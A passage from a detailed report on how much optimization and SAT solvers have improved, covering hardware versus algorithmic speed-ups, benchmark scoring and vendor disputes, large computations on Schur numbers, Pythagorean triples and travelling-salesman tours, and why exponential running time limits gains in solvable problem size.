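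| bell5 | 411 | 0.03 | 13,700 | 687,056 | 915 |
| neos1171737 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 43,725 | 28,354 | 1 |

If hardware made each instance 20 times faster, software sped up nw04 by a factor of less than 2 and neos1171737 by a factor of about 2,200. The largest gains came on instances where the new solvers searched far fewer nodes. But software alone made air05 about ten times faster even though its search tree grew slightly, so the new solvers must also process each node faster. On mas76, the slowest new solver took 45 seconds on a single core, a gain no larger than the increase in clock speed.

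The division between hardware and algorithms is approximate. The old MIP solvers could use only one core, while the new ones could use up to eight, and the researchers counted whichever setting was faster. So the factor of 50 includes some benefit from extra cores, which one could also credit to hardware. Developers also tuned their solvers on MIPLIB instances, which raises the factor further. But the factor leaves out the instances that only the new solvers could finish, where progress was greatest. Koch and colleagues think that, on balance, their averages considerably understate the progress in algorithms.

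The new solvers are also more predictable. Reordering a model's constraints and variables leaves the problem the same but can greatly change how long a solver takes. When Koch and colleagues shuffled each instance ten times, the size of the search tree varied about half as much with the new solvers as with the old ones, with both running on a single core.

### How solvers reduce the search tree

Most of the techniques that MIP solvers have gained since the 1990s reduce the number of nodes. Bixby gives an example from presolve, in which the solver replaces a weak constraint with stronger ones. Suppose a company can open a warehouse and ship up to ten units from it to each of three customers. Let y be 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if not, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shipments. The constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 30y prevents shipments from a closed warehouse. But if the first customer wants ten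 units and the others want none, the LP can set y to one third and include only a third of the opening cost. The solver can derive the stronger constraints x₁ ≤ 10y, x₂ ≤ 10y and x₃ ≤ 10y. These force y to be 1, so the LP includes the full cost and the solver does not need to branch on y.

Other techniques work at different points in the search:

- Newer types of cutting planes exploit particular structures, such as networks that carry several kinds of goods.
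- A heuristic called RINS takes the best plan so far and the current LP solution, fixes the variables on which they agree, and looks for a better plan by solving the much smaller MIP that remains.
- Conflict analysis works out why a branch has no feasible plan and records a constraint that rules out the same failure elsewhere, much like clause learning in SAT.
- Symmetry detection serves the same purpose as in SAT. With ten identical trucks on ten different routes, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to label the same plan, and the solver needs to examine only one.

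These techniques interact, so one cannot simply add or multiply their separate effects. Suppose a model takes 1,000 seconds without presolve or cuts, 20 with presolve alone, 10 with cuts alone and 5 with both, a 200-fold speed-up. Adding only presolve to the basic solver makes it 50 times faster and adding only cuts makes it 100 times faster, which multiply to 5,000. Switching off presolve in the full solver makes it 2 times slower and switching off cuts makes it 4 times slower, which multiply to 8. Here the techniques partly replace each other, but in other cases one strengthens another.

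In the Time Leap Challenge, new SAT solvers and new computers together achieved more than the sum of their separate effects. Koch and colleagues believe that in MIP, improvements in algorithms and hardware now partly work against each other. Recent hardware mainly adds cores, which let a solver process many nodes at once, while better algorithms leave fewer nodes to process. On four of 13 instances that took the new solvers more than half an hour, a single-threaded solver was the fastest.

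They also expect diminishing returns, because each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of instances than earlier ones did. As of 2020, however, solvers were still improving significantly with every release, while gains from hardware had mostly stalled.

### How scoring rules inflate the speed-up

Koch and colleagues' results on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set range from 37 to 8,125 because they varied the time limit and the penalty for a timeout.

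| How a timeout counts | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| As 10 times the limit (PAR-10) | 226 | 1,647 |
| As 100 times the limit (PAR-100) | 1,374 | 8,125 |

A longer limit raises the factor because the new solvers usually finish within minutes, while a timeout by the old ones counts as 24 hours instead of one. The timeout penalty also raises the factor. If the old solvers time out on 70% of instances and the new ones on none, a tenfold penalty multiplies the geometric mean by 10^0.7, or about five, which is close to the increases in the 24-hour column.

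Measured speed differences between solvers also depend on the choice of instances. In 2018 Gurobi announced that it was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress on the new MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, and attributed the test to Hans Mittelmann. But *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019) reports that Gurobi had based these figures on 99 of the 240 instances, which it picked itself. On the full set, Mittelmann measured factors of only 1.48 and 2.01. Gurobi retracted the announcement and apologized.

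### Million-fold and trillion-fold claims

The claim that MIP algorithms have become a million times faster comes from Gurobi. In 2015 Bixby multiplied a 29,530-fold speed-up for CPLEX between versions 1.2 (1991) and 11.0 (2007) by a 38.6-fold speed-up for Gurobi between its first version (2009) and version 6.5, which gives 1.1 million. Bixby could combine the two figures because the first version of Gurobi was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0. By 2017 the Gurobi figure had risen to 43.2 with version 7.0, bringing the total to about 1.3 million, or 1.8-fold a year.

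In a presentation for a company whose software uses Gurobi, Bertsimas and Zhuo (2020), in *Develop More Accurate Machine Learning Models with MIP*, extended the calculation to 2019 and included hardware:

| Factor | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 29,000 |
| Gurobi 1.0 (2009) to 9.0 (2019) | 59 |
| Hardware, 1993 to 2016 | 1,600,000 |

The product is 2.7 trillion, but they give 2.2 trillion. The lower figure matches a software factor of 1.4 million instead of the 1.7 million they state, so it probably comes from an earlier version of the calculation. In 2019 and again in March 2026, Mittelmann also gave a historic speed-up of one trillion, without a derivation either time.

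The hardware factor is the weakest part. It compares the world's fastest supercomputer of 1993, at 59.7 billion operations per second, with that of 2016, at 93 quadrillion. Nobody measured the MIP speed-ups on such machines, and a solver could not have used most of their processors. Bixby's figures imply a much smaller factor. He estimated in 2017 that current software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current computer. If software had become 1.3 million times faster, hardware had become about 4,300 times faster. This factor reduces the total from trillions to about seven billion.

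The factor for CPLEX is also doubtful. Lodi compared the same two versions directly, apparently on the same collection of models, and found a speed-up of 67.9, whereas Bixby reported 29,530. Bixby multiplied the speed-ups from each version to the next, and he does not explain how he counted unfinished models. If he counted only models that both versions in a step finished, multiplying could have inflated his figure. Suppose model X takes 1,000 seconds with version 1 and 10 seconds with versions 2 and 3. Model Y is too hard for version 1, takes 1,000 seconds with version 2 and takes 10 with version 3. The first step gives a factor of 100, from X alone. The second gives 10, the geometric mean of 1 and 100. The product is 1,000, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 100.

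The product is not necessarily too high, since version 1 might have needed years to solve Y. Lodi's figure is a low estimate for the same reason. Within 30,000 seconds, the 1991 version of CPLEX finished only 15% of the models and the 2007 version finished 67%, so the true speed-up on most of them is unknown. Using Lodi's 67.9 in place of 29,000, with a hardware factor of 4,300, gives a total of about 17 million. The evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on how one treats models the old software could not solve.

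Even the speed-up between the same two versions of Gurobi depends on the test. In 2015 Bixby reported a factor of 27.6 from version 1.0 to version 6.0, and two years later he reported 17.6. He does not explain the change, but he may have used a different collection of models.

Even after a million-fold speed-up, solvers still cannot handle many models. By Gurobi's own figures, version 6.5 proved optimality on 75% of 3,550 models within 30,000 seconds. It found a plan with a gap of less than 10% on another 14%, and no plan on 3%.

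### Solvers and benchmarks up to late 2026

After the dispute in 2018, IBM and FICO demanded that Mittelmann remove CPLEX and Xpress from his benchmarks. Mittelmann reports in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* that Gurobi withdrew in August 2024 and MindOpt, another commercial solver, withdrew that December. Independent figures for these solvers therefore end early, at the point when they had become most useful for checking the vendors' claims.

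In Mittelmann's tables, mean times on MIPLIB 2010 instances fell between November 2016 and June 2018 from 76 to 61 seconds for Gurobi (versions 7.0 and 8.0), from 86 to 73 for CPLEX (12.7 and 12.8) and from 158 to 95 for Xpress (8.0 and 8.5). The same version of the open-source solver CBC took slightly longer in 2018 than in 2016, so a faster computer or easier instances probably do not explain the gains. The speedups are about 15% a year for Gurobi, 10% for CPLEX and 38% for Xpress. These are much closer to the 22% that Koch and colleagues found than to Bixby's 1.8-fold a year, although a set of instances that solvers can already handle leaves out the hardest cases.

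The next table shows how many of 240 MIPLIB 2017 instances each solver finished within two hours in Mittelmann's tests. The computers differed, so small changes between years mean little. COPT comes from the Chinese company Cardinal Operations. HiGHS and SCIP are open-source.

| Solver | 2018 | 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX | 195 | – | – |
| Xpress | 180 | – | – |
| Gurobi | 212 | 227 | – |
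| COPT | – | 212 | 219 |
| HiGHS | – | 159 | 162 |
| SCIP | – | 137 | 136 |

COPT has pulled further ahead of the open-source solvers. HiGHS's mean time was about 5.7 times COPT's in 2023 and 7.4 times COPT's in early 2026. But the benchmark set leaves little room for leading solvers to improve. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* presents results from November 2025 in which COPT solved 91% of the instances, and a virtual best solver that combined it with five others solved only 93%.

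Tuning has become a bigger concern as developers use machine learning. At a conference in October 2025, OptVerse, which Mittelmann calls "the AI code", had a mean time of 117 seconds, ahead of COPT's 133. Mittelmann then reordered the constraints and variables of all instances with a new random seed and reran the test. OptVerse slowed to 173 seconds, while COPT, HiGHS and SCIP all became faster. Some solvers may have changed versions in between, but the result suggests that OptVerse had partly adapted to the earlier ordering. In a separate LP test, OptVerse also did relatively worse when Mittelmann added 16 instances that developers could not see.

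GAMS, a company that sells optimization software, started another benchmark in March 2026. Many commercial licences forbid users from publishing comparisons, so GAMS combines COPT, CPLEX and Xpress into virtual solvers that take the best, average or worst result on each instance. It gives each solver ten minutes on each of 233 MIPLIB instances and measures how quickly it finds good plans. A solver's penalty is 2 until it finds a plan, and then usually the plan's relative distance from the optimum. The score, called the primal integral, is the average penalty over the ten minutes. A solver that finds nothing for one minute, then has a plan 10% from the optimum for another minute, and then finds the optimum scores (2 × 60 + 0.1 × 60) / 600 = 0.21. The table gives results from October 2026.

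| Solver | Mean score (lower is better) | Plans found | Proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three commercial solvers | 0.0044 | 232 | 212 |
| cuOpt | 0.0088 | 232 | 86 |
| ReXi | 0.0103 | 223 | 113 |
| Average of three commercial solvers | 0.0122 | 226 | 180 |
| SCIP-Conc | 0.0168 | 223 | 115 |
| Worst of three commercial solvers | 0.0202 | 221 | 144 |
| HiGHS | 0.0447 | 217 | 128 |
| SCIP | 0.0609 | 207 | 82 |

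cuOpt is an open-source solver from the chip company NVIDIA that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). It finds good plans faster than the average commercial solver but proves far fewer of them optimal. As recently as 2020, none of the leading solvers used GPUs, which are best at regular calculations on dense tables of numbers. In MIP and LP models, most variables appear in only a few constraints, so nearly all entries in such a table would be zero.

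On the same type of GPU, cuOpt's mean score fell from 0.0887 in March to 0.0393 in September and 0.0088 in October. The last drop may not be entirely due to better software, because GAMS had found a way to exclude set-up time that it had previously counted for cuOpt on one of its machines, and five seconds without a plan can add 0.017 to a score. The number of instances on which cuOpt proved optimality rose more slowly, from 60 in March to 86 in October.

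For LP, GPUs already compete with the fastest conventional solvers. According to Mittelmann, COPT averaged 25 seconds on an ordinary processor, 21 on a GPU and 15 on a newer GPU in a test on 65 LPs. GPU solvers can also handle very large models. In 1999 the largest LP that Bixby's computer could handle had 1.7 million variables. In early 2026 a GPU solver finished one with 250 million variables in 41 minutes, and at least one of four GPU solvers finished 11 of the 12 very large LPs in the test.

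*What's new in HiGHS?* (Hall, 2026) describes the addition of a GPU-based LP method and a multi-threaded MIP search to the solver. In the GAMS benchmark, upgrading from version 1.12 to version 1.15.1, which can search the tree in parallel, raised the number of instances proved optimal only from 103 to 107 on the same computer. In October, the same build of HiGHS proved 128 on a different computer with a different number of threads. So even within one year, a change of machine could affect the results more than a change of software.

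Running a solver on more cores does not always improve its results. ReXi and SCIP-Conc each run several differently configured copies of SCIP at once, and the copies exchange solutions and bounds. In November 2026 GAMS lifted its thread limit for most solvers but kept a limit of ten copies for these two, because running more had not improved their results and had sometimes made them worse.

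## What very large computing budgets have bought

The comparisons so far gave old and new software roughly the same computing time. Some competition tracks and record computations show how much more current software achieves with far larger budgets. If research resembles this kind of search, these results also suggest how much extra computing power would add without new ideas.

### SAT competition tracks

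The SAT Competition has separate tracks for solvers that run on one core, on one large machine and on a cluster. The table uses the 2026 results from SAtRes. The most computing a solver could use on one formula is the number of cores multiplied by the time limit.

| Track | Cores | Time limit (seconds) | Core-seconds per formula | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 276 |
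| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 | 160,000 | 301 |

The parallel track allowed 6.4 times as much computing as the main track, and its winner solved 24 more formulas. The cloud track allowed five times as much computing as the parallel track, and its winner solved one more formula than the parallel winner. In total, 32 times as much computing solved only 9% more formulas. The larger budget also greatly reduced the waiting time, since the cloud winner had to finish each formula in 200 seconds instead of 5,000.

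The comparison is imperfect because the tracks had different winners. The main-track winner combined Kissat with symmetry breaking, while a parallel solver called mallob-quick won the other two tracks. The choice of solver mattered a great deal, since the runner-up in the parallel track solved only 282 formulas, six more than the main-track winner solved on one core. Mallob-quick was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track, so a better cluster solver might have solved more than 301 formulas.

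The main and parallel tracks also differed in machines and proof requirements. Under the SAT Competition's rules, the main track ran eight formulas at a time on each machine, with 32 GB of memory per solver. The parallel track gave each solver a whole machine with 256 GB. Unlike the main track, the parallel track did not require proofs for formulas without a solution. A second version of mallob-quick, which checks its proofs as it runs, did much worse. But that version also used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so the difference is not purely due to checking.

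The short time limits reduce the benefit of larger computing budgets. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that breaks a formula's symmetries and then simplifies the result with Kissat. The second step can't start until the first finishes, so extra cores do little to shorten this preprocessing, which takes up a larger share of a 200-second limit than of a 1,000-second one. The search runs many copies of Kissat that exchange learned clauses. The copies start from different random choices but are otherwise nearly identical, so some of their work is bound to overlap.

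A run on 32 cores for 5,000 seconds would also use 160,000 core-seconds, and it might solve more than 301 formulas. The SAT Competition's parallel track allowed 5,000 seconds until 2025, when the competition cut the limit to 1,000. The competition also skipped the cloud track that year because it was too demanding to run.

### Longer runs of old MIP solvers

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 and 2020, letting the old ones run for up to 24 hours on a modern computer. Running the old solvers for 24 hours instead of two solved only 14 more instances. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on the 149 MIPLIB 2017 instances that the old ones could not solve in a day.

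Koch and colleagues picture this as a curve of running times, ordered from the easiest instance to the hardest, that is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. A faster computer makes the curve more L-shaped, because the flat part gets lower while the steep part stays almost where it was. Suppose six instances take 1, 10, 100, 1,000, a million and a trillion seconds. In one hour each, the solver finishes four of them. A computer that is 100 times as fast cuts the fourth from 1,000 seconds to 10, but the fifth still takes almost three hours. A new type of cut that suits the fifth instance might remove nearly all of its search tree, so that the solver finishes it in seconds. Koch and colleagues argue that only such improvements really shift the curve.

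Their choice of instances favours this conclusion. They left out every instance that the new solvers could not finish within six hours, so better algorithms could solve every instance that the old solvers missed. But this does not affect the count of 14, because the new solvers could finish everything that the old ones could.

### Supercomputer runs on open MIPLIB instances

Supercomputers have solved some MIP instances that nobody had solved before. ParaSCIP runs SCIP on thousands of cores, with one process handing out parts of the search tree to the others. *Solving Previously Unsolved MIP Instances with ParaSCIP on Supercomputers* (Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that ParaSCIP solved 21 open MIPLIB instances: two from the 2003 edition, 12 from 2010 and seven from 2017. The table gives the computing time for seven of the 2010 instances in core-years, where a core-year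 is one core running for a year.

| Instance | Solved | Most cores at once | Core-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| rmatr200-p20 | 2011 | 160 | 0.04 |
| 50v-10 | 2011 | 1,024 | 0.6 |
| triptim3 | 2015 | 864 | 1 |
| dolom1 | 2014 | 12,288 | 22 |
| reblock354 | 2011 | 2,048 | 52 |
| dc1c | 2012 | 512 | 53 |
| rmine10 | 2015 | 80,000 | 5,660 |

The hardest instance, rmine10, has only 8,439 variables, all yes-or-no choices. Solving it took 48 successive jobs and about 75 days of computing, and used 27 times as many core-years as the other eleven 2010 instances combined. The optimality gap was already down to 0.15% at the end of the first job, so nearly all the computing went into closing that gap, which most users would not need to do.

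ParaSCIP solved about 9% of the 134 instances that were open when the 2010 edition appeared. Other solvers, mainly commercial ones, solved many of the rest. Six instances from the 2003 edition were still open in 2009. ParaSCIP solved two of them in 2010, but the other four were still open ten years later.

Improvements in ordinary solvers can also make a supercomputer unnecessary. ParaSCIP needed 26 minutes on 72 cores to solve supportcase3 for the first time. In 2024 MIPLIB reclassified it and many other instances as easy, which generally means that a commercial solver can solve them within an hour.

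Shinano and colleagues write that a linear speed-up "cannot help to improve solvability" because MIP is NP-hard. That is too strong, since a large enough speed-up will always bring in some instances, but the small number of successes supports the general point. They attribute their results largely to changes in the algorithm that come with using many cores:

- When ParaSCIP sends part of the tree to another core, that core simplifies it from scratch as a separate problem. SCIP does not do this when it runs alone.
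- At the start, all cores can work on the whole problem with different settings. ParaSCIP then keeps the most promising search tree and discards the others.
- When a job reaches the supercomputer's time limit, the researchers can merge similar open branches before restarting, which undoes some poor early choices.

Using many cores is also inefficient. *N2N* (2025), which presents a newer system for distributing SCIP, reports a speed-up of only 22.5 with 1,000 processes, about twice what ParaSCIP achieved in the same test. A core may be busy searching a branch that a single solver would have discarded before reaching it. Idle time is not the main problem, since the cores were idle less than 2% of the time in many of the jobs on rmine10.

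### Schur numbers and Pythagorean triples

Large SAT computations have settled two questions about colouring whole numbers. The older one goes back to Issai Schur in the early twentieth century. It is how large n can be if every number from 1 to n is given one of k colours and no two numbers of the same colour have a sum of that colour. The two numbers may be equal.

With two colours the answer is 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. With three colours the answer is 13, and with four it is 44, as mathematicians have known since 1965. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that the answer for five colours is 160.

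Mathematicians had known since 1994 that 160 was possible, and a solver can find a suitable colouring in under a minute, given a hint about where one of the colours does not appear. The hard part was proving that 161 is impossible. There are about 10²⁷ ways to give 45 numbers four colours, but more than 10¹¹² ways to give 161 numbers five colours, and off-the-shelf solvers could not feasibly finish the proof.

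Heule used cube-and-conquer, a method that combines two kinds of solver. A look-ahead solver first splits the formula into millions of parts. To choose a variable to split on, it tries both values of each candidate and picks one for which both values greatly simplify the formula. A CDCL solver then works on each part. The parts are independent, so thousands of cores can share them with almost no loss of efficiency. Splitting can also save time on a single core. In a test on one part of the Schur problem, the total time was shortest when the look-ahead solver split it into about 10,000 smaller pieces.

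The whole computation took 14 CPU years, or less than three days with 2,400 copies of the solver running in parallel. Early trials had suggested that it would take many decades of CPU time. The usual look-ahead rule favours short clauses, and nearly all the short clauses in this formula forbid two numbers and their sum from sharing a colour. Giving more weight to the clauses that require each number to have a colour worked better. Heule also added clauses that fix the order of the colours, since the solver would otherwise search all 120 ways of swapping them.

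The second question is whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of two add up to the square of the third. In 2008 two researchers managed this for the numbers up to 1,344, which took hundreds of hours of computing, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). By 2015 the record was 7,664. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gave a division for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825.

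They first made the formula smaller. If a number occurs in only one triple, the solver can ignore that triple, because it can always put the number in a group that splits the triple. Ignoring one triple may leave another number in only one triple, so the step can be repeated. This reduced the formula from 6,494 variables to 3,745. The search then took 35,000 CPU hours, or about two days on 800 cores.

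Before adjusting the look-ahead rule by hand, the researchers had estimated that the computation would take 300,000 core-hours, or about 16 days on the 800 cores. The adjustment greatly reduced the computing time, but they could probably have obtained the result without it. Cube-and-conquer also saved time, taking about a third as long in total as CDCL alone on five randomly chosen parts of the problem.

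A separate computation showed why 7,825 is the limit. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot go in either group. The proof that the numbers up to 7,825 have no valid division is about 200 terabytes long, and checking it took another 16,000 CPU hours. For the Schur problem, producing the final proof in a checkable form and verifying it took 36 CPU years, more than twice as long as the search.

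Going from four colours to five took 52 years. With six colours, the answer is at least 536, and there are more than 10⁴¹⁷ ways to colour 537 numbers. Heule thinks the exact answer may be beyond any computational method.

### Travelling-salesman tours

The travelling-salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest tour that visits every place on a list and returns to the start. Researchers can now prove a tour optimal for far more places than they could in 1954, when Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson did so for 49 American cities in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*. They solved a linear program in which the salesman can use a fraction of a road, and added constraints to rule out fractional solutions. MIP solvers later adopted this idea, and the added constraints are called cuts.

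By 1987 the largest traveling salesman problem solved had 532 cities, according to the University of Waterloo, whose researchers have set several of the later records. In 1992 a team used more than 30 computers to solve an instance with 3,038 points on a circuit board (Discover (1993)). The record then rose to 13,509 cities in 1998, 24,978 in 2004 and 85,900 in 2006. *On the solution of traveling salesman problems* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues), which describes the 13,509-city solution, calls the 1954 approach the only known tool for instances with more than several hundred cities. The later records therefore came from refining an old idea and using more computers.

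The 85,900 places are locations in a chip-design problem from the late 1980s. Proving the tour optimal took about 136 CPU years of otherwise idle cluster time between February 2005 and April 2006 (University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*). The university's later records include no larger instance, but its researchers have solved several large problems based on real road maps. In the next table, from the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, subproblems are the nodes of the search tree.

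| Places | Solved | Number of places | Subproblems | CPU years | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 2016 | 49,603 | 830,505 | 231 | 10 |
| UK pubs | 2018 | 49,687 | 557,271 | 250 | 18 |
| Dutch monuments | 2021 | 57,912 | 386,025 | 97 | 6 |
| Japanese shops | 2024 | 40,426 | 113,651 | 43 | 2 |
| South Korean bars | 2025 | 81,998 | 2,121 | 44 | 3 |

The Korean tour has 65% more places than the American one but took less than a fifth of the CPU time. Faster cores may explain part of this difference, but not why the search tree shrank from 830,505 subproblems to 2,121. The researchers spent longer finding cuts before branching, tested 16 ways to split the problem at each branching step, and improved the cuts again at every node. Each subproblem took much longer, but the search needed far fewer of them. The researchers ask whether they were just lucky with this instance.

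A small improvement in the bound can matter a lot, as it did for the Japanese tour. One solution of the linear program gave a lower bound 4,147 seconds below the length of the best tour, which takes 35.6 million seconds to walk. In that solution, the values of the links into and out of one group of shops added up to 2.8. A real tour must cross the edge of the group an even number of times, so the solver could split the problem into a case with at most two crossings and a case with at least four. After more cuts in both cases, the gap was 1,526 seconds.

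The researchers searched the Japanese problem repeatedly, each time starting from a better linear program. The first search began with a gap of 0.026% and did not finish. The fifth began with a gap of 0.012% and proved the tour optimal after 23 CPU years (University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation*). Earlier searches also produced useful cuts for the later ones.

As with rmine10, the best answer was much easier to find than to prove optimal. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a Korean tour within 0.1% of the optimum in an hour and the optimal tour the next day. The proof took until March, about three months later. When a good answer is enough, it therefore takes far less computing than these records required. This does not apply to the Schur and Pythagorean problems, where the proof was the main result.

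### The linear program zib03

A linear program (LP) has no tree of whole-number choices to search, so its size is often the main obstacle. The instance zib03 has 29 million variables and 20 million constraints. When it became public in January 2008, no solver could handle it. The simplex method was unsuitable, and the alternative, a barrier method, needed about 256 GB of memory, which few computers had.

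Christian Bliek solved the problem in April 2009 using CPLEX, with part of the data kept on disk. The run took 139 days on eight threads, and each step of the method took 56 hours. About ten years later, modern software on a computer with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues describe this as a 200-fold speed-up, but the later computer had eleven times as many cores as the first run had threads. If the first run used all its threads and the later run all its cores, total computing time fell by a factor of only about 18. More memory probably helped too, because the later run could keep all its data in memory, using a tenth of the machine's two terabytes.

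Since then, researchers have solved far larger LPs on GPUs using first-order methods, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers and improve the solution in many steps that each take little computation. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that one such method ran five times as fast as a CPU version on small instances and 22 times as fast on large ones, at moderate accuracy. The solutions are usually less precise than those of a barrier method, so the running times are not directly comparable with those for zib03.

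*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) describes a solver that spreads one LP over several GPUs. On eight GPUs, it solved an instance with 1.2 billion variables, about 40 times as many as zib03, in 16 minutes. The same instance took 21 hours on 32 conventional cores in an earlier study. But on the full benchmark of eleven very large LPs, the GPU solver met the earlier study's accuracy standard on nine, only one more than the earlier study did.

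## How exponential running time turns speed-ups into small gains in size

In the 2026 SAT Competition, 32 times as much computing solved only 9% more formulas. Exponential running time is one likely reason. Suppose a solver needs c·b^n steps for a problem with n variables, where c is a constant and b, the growth base, is the factor by which one more variable multiplies the work. With a budget of B steps, the largest solvable problem satisfies c·b^n = B, so

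n = ln(B/c) / ln b

If the solver becomes S times as fast, it can do S·B of the old steps in the same time. The solvable size becomes ln(S·B/c) / ln b, which is the old size plus

ln S / ln b

The gain is a fixed number of variables, whatever the original size. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold speed-up on a budget of 10¹² steps, with c = 1.

| Running time | Largest size before | Largest size after | Gain |
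|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.307^n | 103 | 129 | 26 |
| 2^(n/20) | 797 | 997 | 199 |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |

The base 1.307 is close to the best proven value for 3-SAT, a version of SAT, at least for formulas of any practical size. In the third row, b is 2^(1/20), or about 1.035, so the work doubles only once for every 20 variables added. In the last row, the running time is cubic, and the same speed-up multiplies the size that can be solved by ten.

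A thousandfold speed-up raises the solvable size by 25% in all three exponential rows. The percentage is ln S / ln(B/c), which doesn't depend on the growth base, so a lower base adds more variables but the same percentage. The gain would shrink to 20% for a second thousandfold speed-up and 17% for a third. Doubling the solvable size requires squaring the original budget, here from 10¹² to 10²⁴ steps.

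When solvers speed up exponentially, the size of the problems they can solve in a given time therefore grows only linearly. Koch and colleagues found that MIP algorithms became about 22% faster each year. If that speed-up were the same at every problem size, then with b = 2 the largest solvable problem would grow by one variable every three and a half years. With b = 2^(1/20), it would grow by almost six variables a year.

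### Three kinds of progress

A faster processor divides the running time by roughly the same factor at every problem size, so it adds a fixed number of variables to the largest problem that can be solved in a given time. Some software improvements work the same way. For example, Chaff watched only two alternatives in each clause, which let it make much the same inferences as earlier solvers with less work.

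A smaller growth base multiplies the solvable size instead. One example is Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some of n whole numbers that add up to a target. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni split the numbers into two halves and listed all the sums each half can produce, about 2^(n/2) per list. After sorting both lists, a program can go up one and down the other to find a sum from each that together equal the target. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so a budget of 10¹² steps handles 80 numbers instead of 40, and a budget of 10²⁴ handles 160 instead of 80. Further reductions have been hard to find. More than fifty years later, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an OpenAI model, includes a method that takes 2^(0.49n) steps. With the smaller budget, that raises the limit from 80 numbers to 81.

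The third kind of progress exploits structure and can remove the exponential running time for a class of problems. One example is Richard Bellman's method for Subset Sum, which *Bounded Integer Programming in Almost N^(2d) Time* (2026) takes as a reference point. The method keeps a table with one entry for each total up to the target t. It goes through the n numbers one by one and marks every total it can now reach, which takes about n·t steps. With 1,000 numbers and a target of one million, that is a billion steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying every subset. But the method only helps if the target is small, because a 100-digit target makes the table far too large.

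SAT also has such classes. If every clause has two alternatives, a solver can give a variable a value and follow the forced consequences. If a clause fails, the solver tries the other value. If none fails, every clause containing one of the assigned variables holds, so the solver never has to revisit those values, and the running time is polynomial. This does not work with three alternatives, because making one false leaves two, and neither is forced.

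### What a measured speed-up leaves open

Suppose an old solver takes 2^(n/2) steps on a problem with n variables, and a new one is 1,024 times as fast when n is 80. Any of the three kinds of progress could produce this speed-up.

| New running time | Speed-up at n = 80 | Speed-up at n = 160 | Largest size in the old time for n = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/2) / 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 2^(3n/8) | 1,024 | 1 million | 107 |
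| 2,097·n³ | 1,024 | 140 trillion | 806 |

Neither measurements at a single size nor an average over a benchmark that mixes unrelated models can distinguish these cases. The first two solvers are also almost equally useful at first, although the second's advantage grows with every increase in the budget.

Comparisons of old and new MIP solvers suggest that some speed-ups were more than constant factors. Between 1997 and 2002, the mean speed-up of CPLEX was far larger on the slowest models (528) than on all models (12), whereas a constant factor would have been about the same for both groups. The difference suggests a smaller exponential base or better use of structure, although the old version's bad luck on some models explains part of it. On the instance neos1171737, the search tree shrank to a single node, which looks like a discovery of structure. The tree for air05 grew slightly, so the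 tenfold software gain there looks like a constant factor.

Estimates of the returns to research effort also depend on the measure, since the same work can look very productive when measured by speed and much less so by the size of problem that solvers can handle.

### Proven growth bases for 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three alternatives. The problem is NP-complete even with this limit, and researchers have spent decades lowering the base of the exponential running time they can guarantee for every formula.

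Even simple branching takes fewer steps than trying all assignments. To satisfy the clause "x or y or z", a solver can consider three cases: x is true; x is false and y is true; or x and y are false and z is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables, so the number of steps for n variables, T(n), satisfies T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3). Substituting T(n) = bⁿ gives b³ = b² + b + 1, so b is about 1.839. In 10¹² steps, the solver can then handle 45 variables, compared with 40 if it tries all assignments.

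Uwe Schöning's random walk does much better. It starts from a random assignment and, as long as some clause fails, picks one of that clause's variables at random and flips its value. After a number of steps proportional to n, it restarts from a new random assignment. At least one of the three variables in a failing clause must differ from any given solution, so each flip moves closer to that solution with probability at least 1/3. A walk that starts with j variables different from the solution reaches it with probability about (1/2)^j. Each variable in a random assignment matches the solution with probability 1/2, so the average chance of success is about (1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2)^n = (3/4)^n. About (4/3)^n attempts are therefore enough.

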